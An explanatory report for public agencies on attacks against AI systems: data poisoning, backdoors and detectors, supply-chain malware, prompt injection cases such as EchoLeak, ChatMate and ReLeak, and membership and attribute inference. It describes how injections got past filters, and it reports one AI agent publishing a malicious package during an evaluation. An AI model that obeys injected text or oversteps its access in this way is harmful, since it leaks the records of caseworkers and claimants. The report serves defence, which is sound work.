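An agency that uses a commercial language model inherits whatever the model's developer collected from the web. Some data sets are only lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the content from them. An attacker can buy lapsed addresses and put new content there. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of such threats, about $60 would buy control of 0.01% of the LAION-400M data set, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned images.

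Attackers can also poison training data through public comment sections. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how many planted comments would reach a finished training set. They found comments on 3.4% of crawled pages. The software that extracts text from a page kept 72% of the comments they inserted, and 5.5% of those passed the usual quality filters. Together, these figures imply that a planted comment would reach the training set from about 0.13% of all pages. To place 250 documents, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, or post about 6,300 comments if she used only pages with a comment section. A program could do either. The researchers inserted the comments into stored copies of pages, so they could not measure how many a site's moderators would have deleted first.

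They also tested whether such comments change a model. Before post-training, comments that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, shifted models' preferences. After post-training, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. The larger models were harder to corrupt, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found. One possible reason is that post-training affects a model's general opinions but rarely includes a backdoor's trigger.

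Systems that keep learning after release are more exposed, because attackers can see how the system responds and try again. In 2016, Microsoft had to withdraw its chatbot Tay after less than 24 hours because users had corrupted it through the Twitter conversations it learned from. According to Vassilev and colleagues, attackers also submitted many slightly different samples of one ransomware family to a virus-sharing platform to make the VirusTotal service misclassify that family.

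The best first-hand account is *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) by Bursztein, a member of Google's anti-abuse team. He wrote that spammers regularly reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam" to shift Gmail's filter in their favour. He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018, but did not give their success rate. People can also use false feedback to harm someone else. Bursztein describes users of the forum 4chan who left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app. A benefits office that trains its model on tips from the public could expect malicious tips too.

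He advises limiting how many training examples one person or group can contribute, running the new model alongside the old one before switching, and keeping a fixed set of test cases that every new version must pass. The benefits office could do all of this when it retrains each year, but it would still miss a gang that spread its claims over many names or shifted the model's weights so slowly that each year's model looked much like the last.

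Hospitals or agencies that are not allowed to pool their records can still train a model together. In federated learning, each participant trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the changes in the weights to a central server, which averages them. The server's operators can't check the records because they never see them. A dishonest participant can train on false records or simply send false changes. Suppose ten hospitals take part, and nine report that a certain weight should rise by 0.1. An attacker at the tenth wants the weight to fall by 0.5, so he reports a change of −5.9, which makes the average (0.9 − 5.9) / 10 = −0.5.

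If the server took the median of the members' updates instead of the average, it would ignore the attacker's. Designers have proposed many rules of this kind, but Vassilev and colleagues report that a determined attacker can get around them by tailoring his changes to the rule. Most backdoors planted this way fade unless the attacker keeps taking part, but in a scheme whose members take part in every round, he can keep renewing them.

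### Models, files and packages from suppliers

A dishonest contractor can poison the data, alter the training program or edit the weights directly. An agency will normally test the delivered model on cases the contractor has not seen, but the backdoored traffic-sign networks would have passed such a test.

Testing the delivered version may not be enough. Agencies often compress a model, for instance by rounding its weights, so that it runs on cheaper computers. Smith and Ingram cite research in which the compression itself is the trigger, so a model could pass every test at full precision and misbehave only after the agency compresses it.

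An honest contractor can also unknowingly use corrupted tools. Training software draws random numbers to set the starting weights and order the training records. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi, 2026) describes how an attacker who controls these numbers can plant a backdoor without adding any false records. The attacker could also distort the noise in randomised smoothing, so that the method certifies a model as robust when it is not.

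Other supply-chain attacks use ordinary malware. Smith and Ingram report that malicious model files were still turning up on Hugging Face in early 2025, a year after the first large batch, even though the site had added safeguards. The problem is still the Pickle file format. Some software libraries have introduced a safe way to load models but still load older files unsafely, so an attacker can bypass the protection by making a new file look old.

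Attackers also target the code packages that developers install. In late 2022, attackers uploaded a package called torchtriton to Python's public index, using the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework. Installers that gave the public index priority downloaded the malicious version, which sent user names and private files to the attackers. By 2026 such attacks had become much larger. SC Media reports that self-spreading malware struck in two waves in May and June, first compromising more than 170 packages with over 518 million downloads, then putting malicious code into 32 of Red Hat's packages for cloud services. The malware spread partly through the configuration files of AI coding assistants.

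The same roundup includes a case that did not involve a criminal. An AI agent that Anthropic was evaluating came across setup instructions for a package that did not exist, and published a malicious package to the public index itself. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. Intrusions like these can also make poisoning possible.

### Checking the data

A provenance check establishes where data or a model came from and whether anyone has changed it since. The publisher computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the file that changes if the file does, and signs it. The user recomputes the hash and compares the two. This stops attackers who buy lapsed web addresses to replace the images a data set links to, provided that the data set came with a hash for each image. It also detects a model file that someone swapped in transit. But a file that its publisher poisoned still has a valid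 signature. Similarly, a comment planted on a respectable website does come from that website, and the benefits office knows who supplied each claim, even though some of those people are attackers.

Data cleaning looks for records that do not fit with the rest of the data. One early method trains the model with and without a given record and discards the record if it lowers accuracy. Other methods look for outliers, or for groups of records that produce unusual values inside the network. According to Vassilev and colleagues, these methods work best when the attacker controls a fairly large share of the data, and they are weaker against stealthy attacks. Some failed completely against poisoned malware samples with correct labels. The gang's claims in the benefits example would be just as hard to remove, because each claim is genuine. The documents planted by Hu and colleagues contained ordinary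 prose, which gave a filter little to detect.

A more resource-intensive approach gives a guarantee without finding the poisoned records. The office splits its records into, for example, 101 separate parts, trains a model on each, and lets the models vote. A poisoned record can then change at most one vote. If 70 models vote to flag a claim and 31 do not, an attacker has to change 20 votes to reverse the result, so the decision is safe against any 19 poisoned records. However, each model is less accurate because it has seen only about 1% of the data, and a gang could plausibly file the 20 claims needed to exceed the guarantee.

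### Checking the finished model

An agency that buys a model often cannot see the training data and can examine only the model itself. In 2019 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI, a programme on this problem. Its testers trained large numbers of clean and backdoored models, and research teams submitted detectors to run on models the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, January 2026) reported the results, including that the teams had settled on two main methods.

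Weight analysis inspects a model for statistical oddities in its weights. The investigator computes summary statistics of the weights for many models known to be clean or backdoored, then trains a detector to tell them apart. The method is fast because nobody has to run the suspect model. It worked best on small models and when there were similar models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor were too slight to detect among so many weights.

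In trigger reconstruction, which TrojAI called trigger inversion, the investigator searches for a small pattern for each label that would make the model assign that label to most images. If a tiny patch in one corner makes the model read every digit as a 7, the model probably has a backdoor. This was arguably the most successful method in the programme, especially on larger models, but it takes far more computation. It also tends to assume a fixed pattern, and an attacker can use one that changes with the image or covers all of it.

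Triggers are harder to find in text, because a trigger of only five words from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 3 × 10²³ possible forms and the investigator does not know which bad behaviour to look for. Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete. The programme did not cover agents or models with more than about 7 billion weights.

Detectors also raised false alarms. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to treat grass as a sign of a cow, and this accidental shortcut can look like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call such flaws "natural trojans", and an attacker can exploit them too. Many detectors were fitted too closely to the models used to develop them, and did worse when testers changed training details such as the learning rate.

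Some of the best detection scores depended on the backdoor being strong. In one round on language models, four detectors separated clean from backdoored models perfectly when every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. On a small set of models with less reliable backdoors, their results varied widely and in the worst case were close to guessing. In an earlier round on models that answer questions, weaker backdoors had made little difference. The rare-string backdoor of Hu and colleagues was weak by this standard, since it worked on about a tenth of prompts, but an attacker who can try repeatedly does not need a reliable trigger.

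Testers had more success with a simple detector trained on the values inside a language model as it ran. It usually detected when the backdoor was active, with a median score of 0.993, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. But the testers trained it on examples of the triggers, which an agency with an unfamiliar model would not know. A proof also shows that some backdoors are impossible to detect.

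An agency that finds a backdoor may not be able to remove it. The TrojAI teams tried retraining, cutting out suspicious parts of the network, and training a new model to imitate the old one. These methods weakened backdoors, but nobody could be sure that a treated model was clean. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend controls on what an agent may do, because their attack has to end in a command that the owner can block, whatever the trigger was. The owner of a fraud model can't block an attack this way, because a score of 0.02 looks the same whether the claim contains the trigger or is honest.

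## How does an AI assistant become a way into an agency's records and systems?

A backdoor requires someone to tamper with a model before the agency uses it. An assistant built on an untampered language model can still end up serving an attacker, because it takes instructions in ordinary language and outsiders write much of what it reads. In prompt injection, an attacker writes text that the model treats as an instruction. (The prompt is everything the model receives before it starts its answer.)

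In direct prompt injection, the person using the model types the malicious instructions. For example, a member of the public might type a message that gets a benefits chatbot to ignore its restrictions. She can then do whatever the chatbot can do, which is little if it only answers questions about permits and a great deal if it can open any claimant's file. In indirect prompt injection, a third party puts instructions in a document, email or web page that someone else's assistant later reads. The attacker may have no access to the assistant, but if it follows the instructions, it does so with the access of the employee using it.

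### One stream of text

When a caseworker asks an assistant to summarise a letter, the software around the model builds a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, her request and the text of the letter. It often adds passages found by searching her emails and files, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) points out that this search gives attackers an opening, since anyone who can email her can supply a passage.

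The model receives all of this as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers and combines the numbers from all the earlier tokens to choose the next token of its answer. The developer can put markers around the letter, but the markers are tokens too. Training can make the model much less likely to act on a command between them, but it cannot rule this out, because no step in the calculation prevents the letter from influencing what the model does next.

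A model that ignored everything resembling an instruction would be a poor assistant. A claimant may write that page 3 lists her income and that the office should use her new address. The caseworker wants the assistant to look at page 3 and mention the new address. The assistant has to distinguish these requests from a request to search the caseworker's mailbox, using only the meaning of the words and their context.

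### Why the cure for SQL injection does not work here

Programmers have dealt with a similar problem in databases. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to most databases. Suppose a website copies whatever a visitor types in the "name" box into an SQL command. A visitor who types a piece of SQL instead of a name may get the database to run it and return every record. Programmers prevent this with a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a gap where the name belongs, and the database interprets the command before it fills the gap. The database then treats whatever the visitor typed only as a name.

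David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in December 2025 that language models have no such cure. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* explains that a database handles instructions and data differently, while a language model only predicts the next token. He therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection completely. He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program with special privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers a language model "inherently confusable". Its owner should assume that some injections will work and limit the damage they can do. If an agency can't accept the remaining risk, a language model may be unsuitable.

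He also fears a repeat of what happened with SQL injection. The attack dates from the 1990s and peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. A decade of leaks followed before better defaults made the attack rare. Organisations are now adding language models to most of their software in the same way.

Others share his view of the underlying problem. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) also says that prevention is impossible in the general case, but adds that developers are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. A model has no internal boundary between instructions and data, so it cannot offer a guarantee like that of a parameterised query, but it could still fail so rarely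 that an agency would accept the risk. The software around the model, however, can keep the two apart. An email program, for example, can identify which messages came from outside.

### A claimant's letter

Suppose the benefits office from the earlier examples gives its caseworkers an assistant that can search their mailboxes and all the case files they can open. An attacker files a claim and attaches a letter containing a passage no reader would notice, perhaps because it is white text on a white page. The table shows what happens next.

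| What happens | Permission that makes it possible | What the office would lose by withdrawing it |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker uploads the letter | Anyone may submit documents, and the office stores them unchanged | Documentary evidence from claimants |
| A caseworker asks for a summary, and the assistant reads the hidden passage with the rest | The assistant may read material from outsiders | Summaries of claimants' documents, a main reason for having the assistant |
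| The assistant follows the passage and searches the mailbox and other people's files | The assistant has all of the caseworker's own access | Nothing for this task, since the summary needs only one file |
| The assistant puts what it finds into a message, or into the web address of a link or image in its answer | It may send messages without approval, or include outside addresses in its answers | Some convenience |
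| The message goes out, or the caseworker's software contacts the address to fetch the image, and the attacker's server records the data | The office's network allows connections to unknown sites | Access to some sites until someone approves them |

FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, explains that an attacker using prompt injection does not need to break in, because the attack misuses access the AI system already legitimately has.

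The programmer Simon Willison calls a dangerous combination of permissions the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. A Japanese news report, HeadTopics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開*, quotes a researcher who observes that the same three features make an assistant useful. In the benefits office, however, the caseworker's request required much less than the assistant could do, and an assistant that could open only the claimant's own file could not have leaked anyone else's data.

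### EchoLeak and its successors

In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim Security found that much the same sequence worked against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read the emails and files its user can read. They named the flaw EchoLeak. The attacker sent an employee one email. When the employee later asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve that email, Copilot collected sensitive details from other material and put them into the address of an image in its answer. The employee's software fetched the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker's server without the employee clicking on anything.

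Microsoft had three defences: a classifier that checked incoming text for injected instructions, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a browser rule that blocked images from unapproved sites. The researchers got past all three. They bypassed the browser rule by sending the request through a Microsoft service on the approved list.

Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used EchoLeak against a customer. Aim had reported it privately, and Microsoft fixed its servers in May 2025, a month before the public announcement. Reddy and Gujral call it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, by which they mean that it worked on a commercial product. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) records that Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it at 7.5.

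A lack of evidence that this kind of attack has occurred is a little less reassuring than it is for most attacks. The attacker's email told Copilot not to mention the email, so a victim would have seen at most what looked like a broken image. Microsoft runs Copilot's servers, so it was better placed than its customers to look for signs of the attack. In a similar demonstration called ShadowLeak, an email made ChatGPT's research tool send out data from a connected Gmail account. The tool sent the data from OpenAI's servers, so the victim's own computers and network might have shown no trace of it.

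Researchers have kept finding new ways to attack the same product. Underhill (2026), in *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, describes a flaw that could have exposed data after one click. In another attack, ChatMate, hidden instructions in a document led Copilot to break out of the closed environment where it runs code. The attacker could then question the victim's Copilot from another screen, while the victim saw only a harmless answer about the document. Microsoft fixed the flaw in April 2026 and paid the researchers $48,000.

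On 3 December 2026 the EchoLeak team, now at Cato Networks, published three more flaws under the name ReLeak. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, attackers could extract data through the Bing search engine, a background service that opened links in documents Copilot had created, or Copilot's code environment. Rules about which images a browser may load don't affect requests from Microsoft's own servers. Microsoft patched all three flaws between September and November, and Cato knew of no affected customers. TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) adds that Copilot refused a blunt instruction but complied when the same request looked like a routine business requirement. Nearly two years after EchoLeak, Microsoft had blocked particular routes for extracting data, but Copilot could still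 treat the text of an email as an instruction.

### The cases in the CIS report

The Center for Internet Security (CIS), a US nonprofit that helps state and local governments with security, judged in its March 2026 report *Prompt Injections* that these attacks are "likely an increasing threat" to them, because so many have adopted generative AI and because attackers intend to target it. CIS also cites public reports that attackers are already testing injections to steal information and gain access to systems.

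Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* summarises the report's cases. In one demonstration, a coding assistant read a documentation page with hidden instructions and sent pieces of code and a cloud-service key to an outside address that its default settings already approved. The GeminiJack attack worked through shared documents and calendar entries that Google's Gemini Enterprise retrieved when an employee ran a search. Google responded by separating two of its products.

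The Morris II worm demonstrated how an injection might spread. An email assistant stored a malicious email in the database it searched when writing replies. Its replies then contained the malicious instructions, along with sensitive information, and could infect the next recipient's assistant. An assistant with long-term memory has a similar weakness, because an instruction stored there can take effect weeks later in an unrelated conversation. In the benefits office, one claimant's letter could then affect the summaries of other people's claims. IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* reports that most examples so far have come from researchers rather than criminals.

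The fourth case happened outside a laboratory. In July 2025 an update to Amazon's coding assistant, Amazon Q, contained a prompt that told the assistant to delete files, shut down servers and remove cloud data. Amazon issued a patch two days later. Because the instructions came in the product's own update, this was as much a supply-chain attack as an injection, and filtering incoming documents would not have helped.

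None of the four cases targeted a public body. CIS's forecast for state and local governments therefore rests mainly on their growing use of these tools and on what attackers seem to want, rather than on recorded losses.

### How often injections succeed

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published tests of agent hijacking, its term for an indirect injection that makes an agent take harmful actions. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* used AgentDojo, a test environment from ETH Zurich in which an agent encounters a planted instruction while doing an ordinary task with simulated tools for office work, travel, messaging or banking. The tested agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models.

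The strongest existing attack hijacked the model 11% of the time. CAISI and its British counterpart then developed new attacks for this model on some of the office tasks and tested them on the rest. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, although the team had developed them only on office tasks. The model is long out of date, but its resistance to known attacks poorly predicted its resistance to new ones, as with many defences against evasion.

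CAISI also measured the effect of repetition. A language model may respond differently to the same text each time, so an attacker who fails once can simply try again. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1% and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Real tries are not fully independent. The table compares the formula with CAISI's result and figures from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat, and Anthropic's September 2026 system card (a developer's report on its own model) for Claude Fable 5.1.

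| Source and model | Success on one try | Success with repetition | If tries were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five malicious tasks | 57% | 80% in 25 tries | Almost 100% |
| The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.5, "very strong" attacks | 4.7% | 63% in 100 tries | 99% |
| VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen without safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 tries | Almost 100% |
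| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1, benchmark attacks | 0.1% | 1.0% in 15 tries | About 1.5% |

The tests differ, so the rows can't be read as a steady trend. In each test, repetition helped the attacker a great deal but less than the formula predicts, probably because some targets are harder than others. If an attack succeeds 2% of the time on half of an agency's tasks and never on the other half, the average is still 1% per try, but after 100 tries on each task the attacker has succeeded on only 43% of them.

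An attacker can also repeat an attack by sending it to many people. A letter can fool a caseworker too, but caseworkers each use their own judgement, while copies of the same assistant share the same weaknesses. Suppose an injection works once in a thousand readings, and an attacker emails it to 1,000 caseworkers whose assistants summarise their inboxes. The formula again gives a 63% chance that at least one assistant follows the injected instructions.

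### The figures of 2026

The security firm Gray Swan tested agents in a public competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian et al., 2026) reports that 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models. To succeed, an attempt had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the answer shown to the user. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

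CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that every model was successfully attacked at least once and that more capable models were not consistently safer. Attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round. An attacker who can't query an agency's assistant could therefore practise on a robust commercial model, much as attackers practise evasion on a substitute model.

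Gray Swan built a benchmark from attacks used in its competitions, and the best scores on it improved quickly during 2026. In the September results, an attacker with 15 tries succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 1.0% of cases. The rate was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the strongest model from another company, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others. An agency's choice of model can therefore change its exposure to these attacks by a factor of 20 or more.

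These benchmark attacks are fixed, but Anthropic's card also reports a test with an attacker that adapts. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 tries at each. Without extra safeguards, 57% of its attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, and it got through at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. With a filter that inspects incoming text, 13% of attempts succeeded, but over 200 tries the attacker still got through at least once in 36 scenarios.

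Anthropic describes this test as deliberately generous to the attacker, who in reality would know less about the target and would risk detection with each failed attempt. That risk depends on someone monitoring the assistant, so an agency that does not log what its assistant reads and does gives the attacker conditions close to those of the test.

In the same test, a separate safety classifier sent about 64% of requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, because they looked like hacking. Every successful attack came through the older model. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and none of those attacks worked. Those requests may have contained the weaker attacks, since the classifier had selected them. Even so, an agency that buys a robust model needs to know which model will answer its requests.

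Results also depend on the kind of work. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 prompt injection attempts in one coding test but did badly when it operated a computer through its screen. In September, only 2 of 2,800 attempts to hijack Fable 5.1 succeeded when it worked on screen, but it was easier to hijack in the coding test with the stronger attacker. A single percentage for "prompt injection" is of little use unless the vendor also gives the task, the attacker and the number of tries.

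Vendors do not make it easy to judge this risk. VentureBeat found that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reported tests of only one type of connection, against attacks the company already knew. Anthropic publishes more, but Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticised an earlier Anthropic card for reporting weaker resistance to prompt injection without emphasis, under a reassuring headline.

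### Training and filters

Developers train models to give the user's instructions priority over any that appear in a document. The falling benchmark rates suggest that this helps, although a developer's card rarely separates the effect of training from other changes. However, Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. Zorz warns that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times over. Training on many rewordings of one attack gives a model little practice at resisting others.

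Filters work outside the model. The simplest look for suspicious phrases, and David C advises against relying on them because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Better filters are models trained to detect passages meant to direct the assistant. They can greatly reduce successful attacks. In Anthropic's tests of browser agents, its old safeguards cut the success rate of attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 only from 13.8% to 10.7%, while improved ones cut it to 2.0%. But attackers can evade a trained filter like any other classifier, as EchoLeak and ReLeak both showed.

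Developers can also mark untrusted text so that the model recognises it more easily. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes Microsoft's version, called spotlighting. David C accepts that marking makes injection harder, but it is still an attempt to teach a distinction the model does not enforce.

A second filter can check what the assistant is about to do. Anthropic combines one with its filter on incoming text, so an attack has to get past both. In September's browser tests, which covered 110 scenarios, 2.64% of attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded without safeguards and none succeeded with both filters. The red team had developed those attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the tests used fixed attacks and don't show how well the two filters would stop an attacker who had practised on them.

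### Limiting what the assistant can do

David C relies mainly on limits that ordinary software enforces, because an injection can't make that software change its rules. He recommends that when a model reads something from a person, its privileges drop to what that person would have, a principle from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Once the assistant has opened the claimant's letter, it may do only what the office would let the claimant do, so it can summarise the letter but can't search the caseworker's mailbox.

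At an event for US federal agencies that MeriTalk covered, a security vendor's technology chief said that AI agents should have their own identities instead of inheriting a user's credentials. Another vendor's representative wanted the network to block every connection that an agency had not explicitly approved. "Don't rely on the instructions you've given AI to provide the guardrails," he said. Both companies have products to sell, but their advice matches David C's.

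Information flow control, used in Microsoft's FIDES system, is a more flexible version of the same idea. Suppose the office's software labels the letter "outside" and the other case files "confidential". Anything the assistant writes after reading both carries both labels, and a fixed rule blocks anything with both labels from being sent to an outside address, however the attacker words the letter.

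Another design has the assistant choose its steps before it opens the letter. For a summary, the steps might be to read the letter, write the summary and show it to the caseworker. The letter can then affect the wording of the summary but cannot make the assistant run a search or send a message.

These limits hinder the assistant more when the task is less predictable. A caseworker may want it to read a letter from an employer, decide which other claims the letter affects, and check them. The assistant's plan then has to depend on what the letter says, and it needs files that the employer isn't allowed to see. The office can ask the caseworker to approve each step, but after dozens of requests in a day she may approve them without reading them.

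Limits also depend on the software that enforces them. Copilot's code environment was supposed to have no connection to the internet, but both ChatMate and ReLeak got data out of it. ChatMate relied on a conventional flaw in the software that ran the environment. Microsoft could repair that flaw completely, which is an advantage over trying to make a model resist every malicious instruction.

Hidden text can alter an assistant's summary even if the assistant cannot send data. David C gives the example of a recruiter's assistant that scores CVs, one of which contains a hidden request for approval. The attack works without a mailbox or an outside connection. In the benefits office, hidden text could lead the assistant to report that an employer had confirmed the claimant's wages. If the caseworker enters this in the three-input fraud model, x₃ changes from 0 to 1 and a score of 0.87 falls to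 0.48, too low for the office to investigate.

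## What can a model reveal about the people whose records trained it?

Access limits control which files an assistant can open, but they don't affect what the model learned in training. That information stays in the weights even after the office deletes the files it came from. An attacker who can query the model can sometimes recover part of it without access to the files.

### Why models memorise

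Training reduces the model's loss, which for the fraud model is −ln(q) on each claim, where q is the probability the model gives to the correct label. In the worked example, the model first gave an honest claim with a shared bank account a 0.13 chance of being honest, a loss of 2.0. One training step on that claim raised the chance to 0.20 and cut the loss to 1.6. In a model with four weights, the effect of that step doesn't last long because training on thousands of other claims keeps changing the same weights, but a neural network with millions of weights can fit an unusual record almost separately from the rest.

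A model that does much better on its training records than on new ones is overfitted. Sehatbakhsh and colleagues call overfitting an important cause of privacy leaks, and add that attacks may become easier as the training set gets smaller. But a model that does well on new records overall can still memorise unusual ones from its training data. Duddu and colleagues link successful privacy attacks to the "tail" of the data, the records unlike most others. Feldman (2020), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argues that this is hard to avoid because, when a rare kind of case appears only once in the training data, a model can get the next such case right only by memorising the first. The people with the most unusual records are therefore the most exposed, and a model that did not memorise their records would be less accurate for similar people.

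A model can memorise only a limited amount of its training data. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained language models on random strings, which contain no general patterns to learn, and found that the models stored about 3.6 bits per weight. Models trained on real text memorised it until they reached capacity, then relied more on general patterns and kept less of each document.

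### Was this person in the training data?

Membership inference means working out whether a given person's record was in the training data. This can be a serious disclosure. For example, the benefits office trains its model on claims that investigators have settled, so anyone whose record is in the training data has been investigated.

Xue, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Leaks by Adversaries*, describe the usual test as a game. A referee trains a model, then secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to show the attacker a record from the training data or one from outside it. The attacker queries the model to guess where the record came from, and a random guess would be right half the time.

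The simplest attack uses a loss threshold. The attacker guesses "member" if

loss(model's output, true label) ≤ τ

where τ is a cut-off that she chooses. She needs the record, its true label and the model's score. The weakness of this attack is that many records have a low loss because they are easy. A claimant with one bank account, one address and a confirmed employer gets a low fraud score whether or not her claim was in the training data.

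In 2017, Shokri and colleagues introduced an attack that uses shadow models, which are imitations of the target that the attacker trains on similar data. She knows which records went into each shadow model, so she can train another model to recognise how outputs differ between records that were used in training and records that were not. In tests on models trained on shopping records, the attack was right 94% of the time against those built with Google's online service and 74% of the time against those built with Amazon's.

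The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, which Carlini, Chien and colleagues published in 2022 in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, asks how each particular record behaves. The attacker trains many shadow models, about half of them on data that include the record. For each one she computes the log-odds of the correct label, ln(q / (1 − q)), which tends to follow a bell curve. She then compares how likely the real model's value is under the two curves:

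Λ = (likelihood if the record was in) / (likelihood if it was out)

Suppose the log-odds for an unusual honest claim average 3.0 in shadow models trained with it and 1.5 in those trained without it, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in both cases. The office's model gives 2.8. This is 0.4 standard deviations from the first average and 2.6 from the second, so Λ = e^((2.6² − 0.4²)/2), or about 27. For an easy claim the averages might be 5.1 and 5.0, and a value of 5.2 from the office's model gives Λ = 1.06, which is almost no evidence. The easy claim would still rank first under a loss threshold, because the model is more confident about it.

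LiRA takes a lot of computing and needs the model's scores. If a service returns only a label, the attacker can adapt a method from evasion attacks. Xue and colleagues count the steps it takes to turn a record into an adversarial example, since training records tend to need more steps, and one version of their attack works with labels alone. In tests where scores were available, the attack reached 0.89 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) against one network trained on a standard set of images, but only 0.67 to 0.74 against three other designs trained on the same images. The agency's choice of design can therefore matter a good deal, as can its other defences. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) cites research in which adversarial training, the standard protection against evasion, made a model more vulnerable to privacy attacks.

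### How many of the names are right?

In the game, half the records are members. A real attacker usually starts with a long list of people, few of whom were in the training data. Suppose she has 100,000 candidates, of whom 1,000 were. Her attack finds 10% of the members and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of everyone else, which is close to what LiRA achieved on a standard image task. She names

1,000 × 10% = 100 people correctly

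99,000 × 0.1% = 99 people wrongly

About half of the people she identifies as members are members, a large gain over the 1% chance for a name picked at random from her list.

If an attack with 94% accuracy is run on 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom were in the training data, and its errors fall equally on members and non-members, it finds 940 of the members but also names 5,940 people who were not in the data. Only 14% of the people it names are members. This is why Carlini and colleagues argued for judging attacks by how many members they find at a very low rate of false alarms. A vendor's report that membership inference has an "accuracy" of 51% does not rule out an attack that identifies a few people almost with certainty.

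Large language models have mostly resisted these attacks. Duan and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that some early successes came from a flaw in the tests. The "non-member" texts were newer than the training data, so an attack could succeed by detecting the date. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) then tested LiRA on models of up to a billion weights, which required training many reference models from scratch. LiRA beat guessing but scored below 0.7 in realistic settings. For many individual texts, the verdict varied so much with the random choices made in training that it was no better than a coin toss. A language model is trained on most documents only once or a few times among billions of words, which leaves a much fainter trace than repeated training on a few thousand claims.

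### Filling in a missing fact

In attribute inference, an attacker who already knows that someone's record exists uses the model and other facts about the person to work out one entry in it. Suppose she knows that a claimant shares a bank account with two others and has moved once, and a contact at a partner organisation tells her that the claimant's fraud score was 0.87. The model would have given a score of 0.48 if an employer had confirmed the claimant's wages, so she can infer that no employer did.

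The best-known study concerns warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies greatly between patients, partly for genetic reasons. Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, attacked a model that recommends a dose from a patient's age, height, weight, race, other medicines and two genes. Their attacker knows everything except the genes, and also knows the dose on which the patient settled. She runs the model once for each possible version of a gene, sees which predictions come close to the real dose, and weights the answers by how common each version is. If the three versions give 42, 31 and 21 milligrams a week and the patient takes 22, she will choose the third unless it is very rare. (These doses are invented.)

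The attack, which the researchers named model inversion, predicted one of the genes up to 22% more accurately than guessing based only on how common each version was. It was nearly as accurate as a model trained on the original data to predict that gene.

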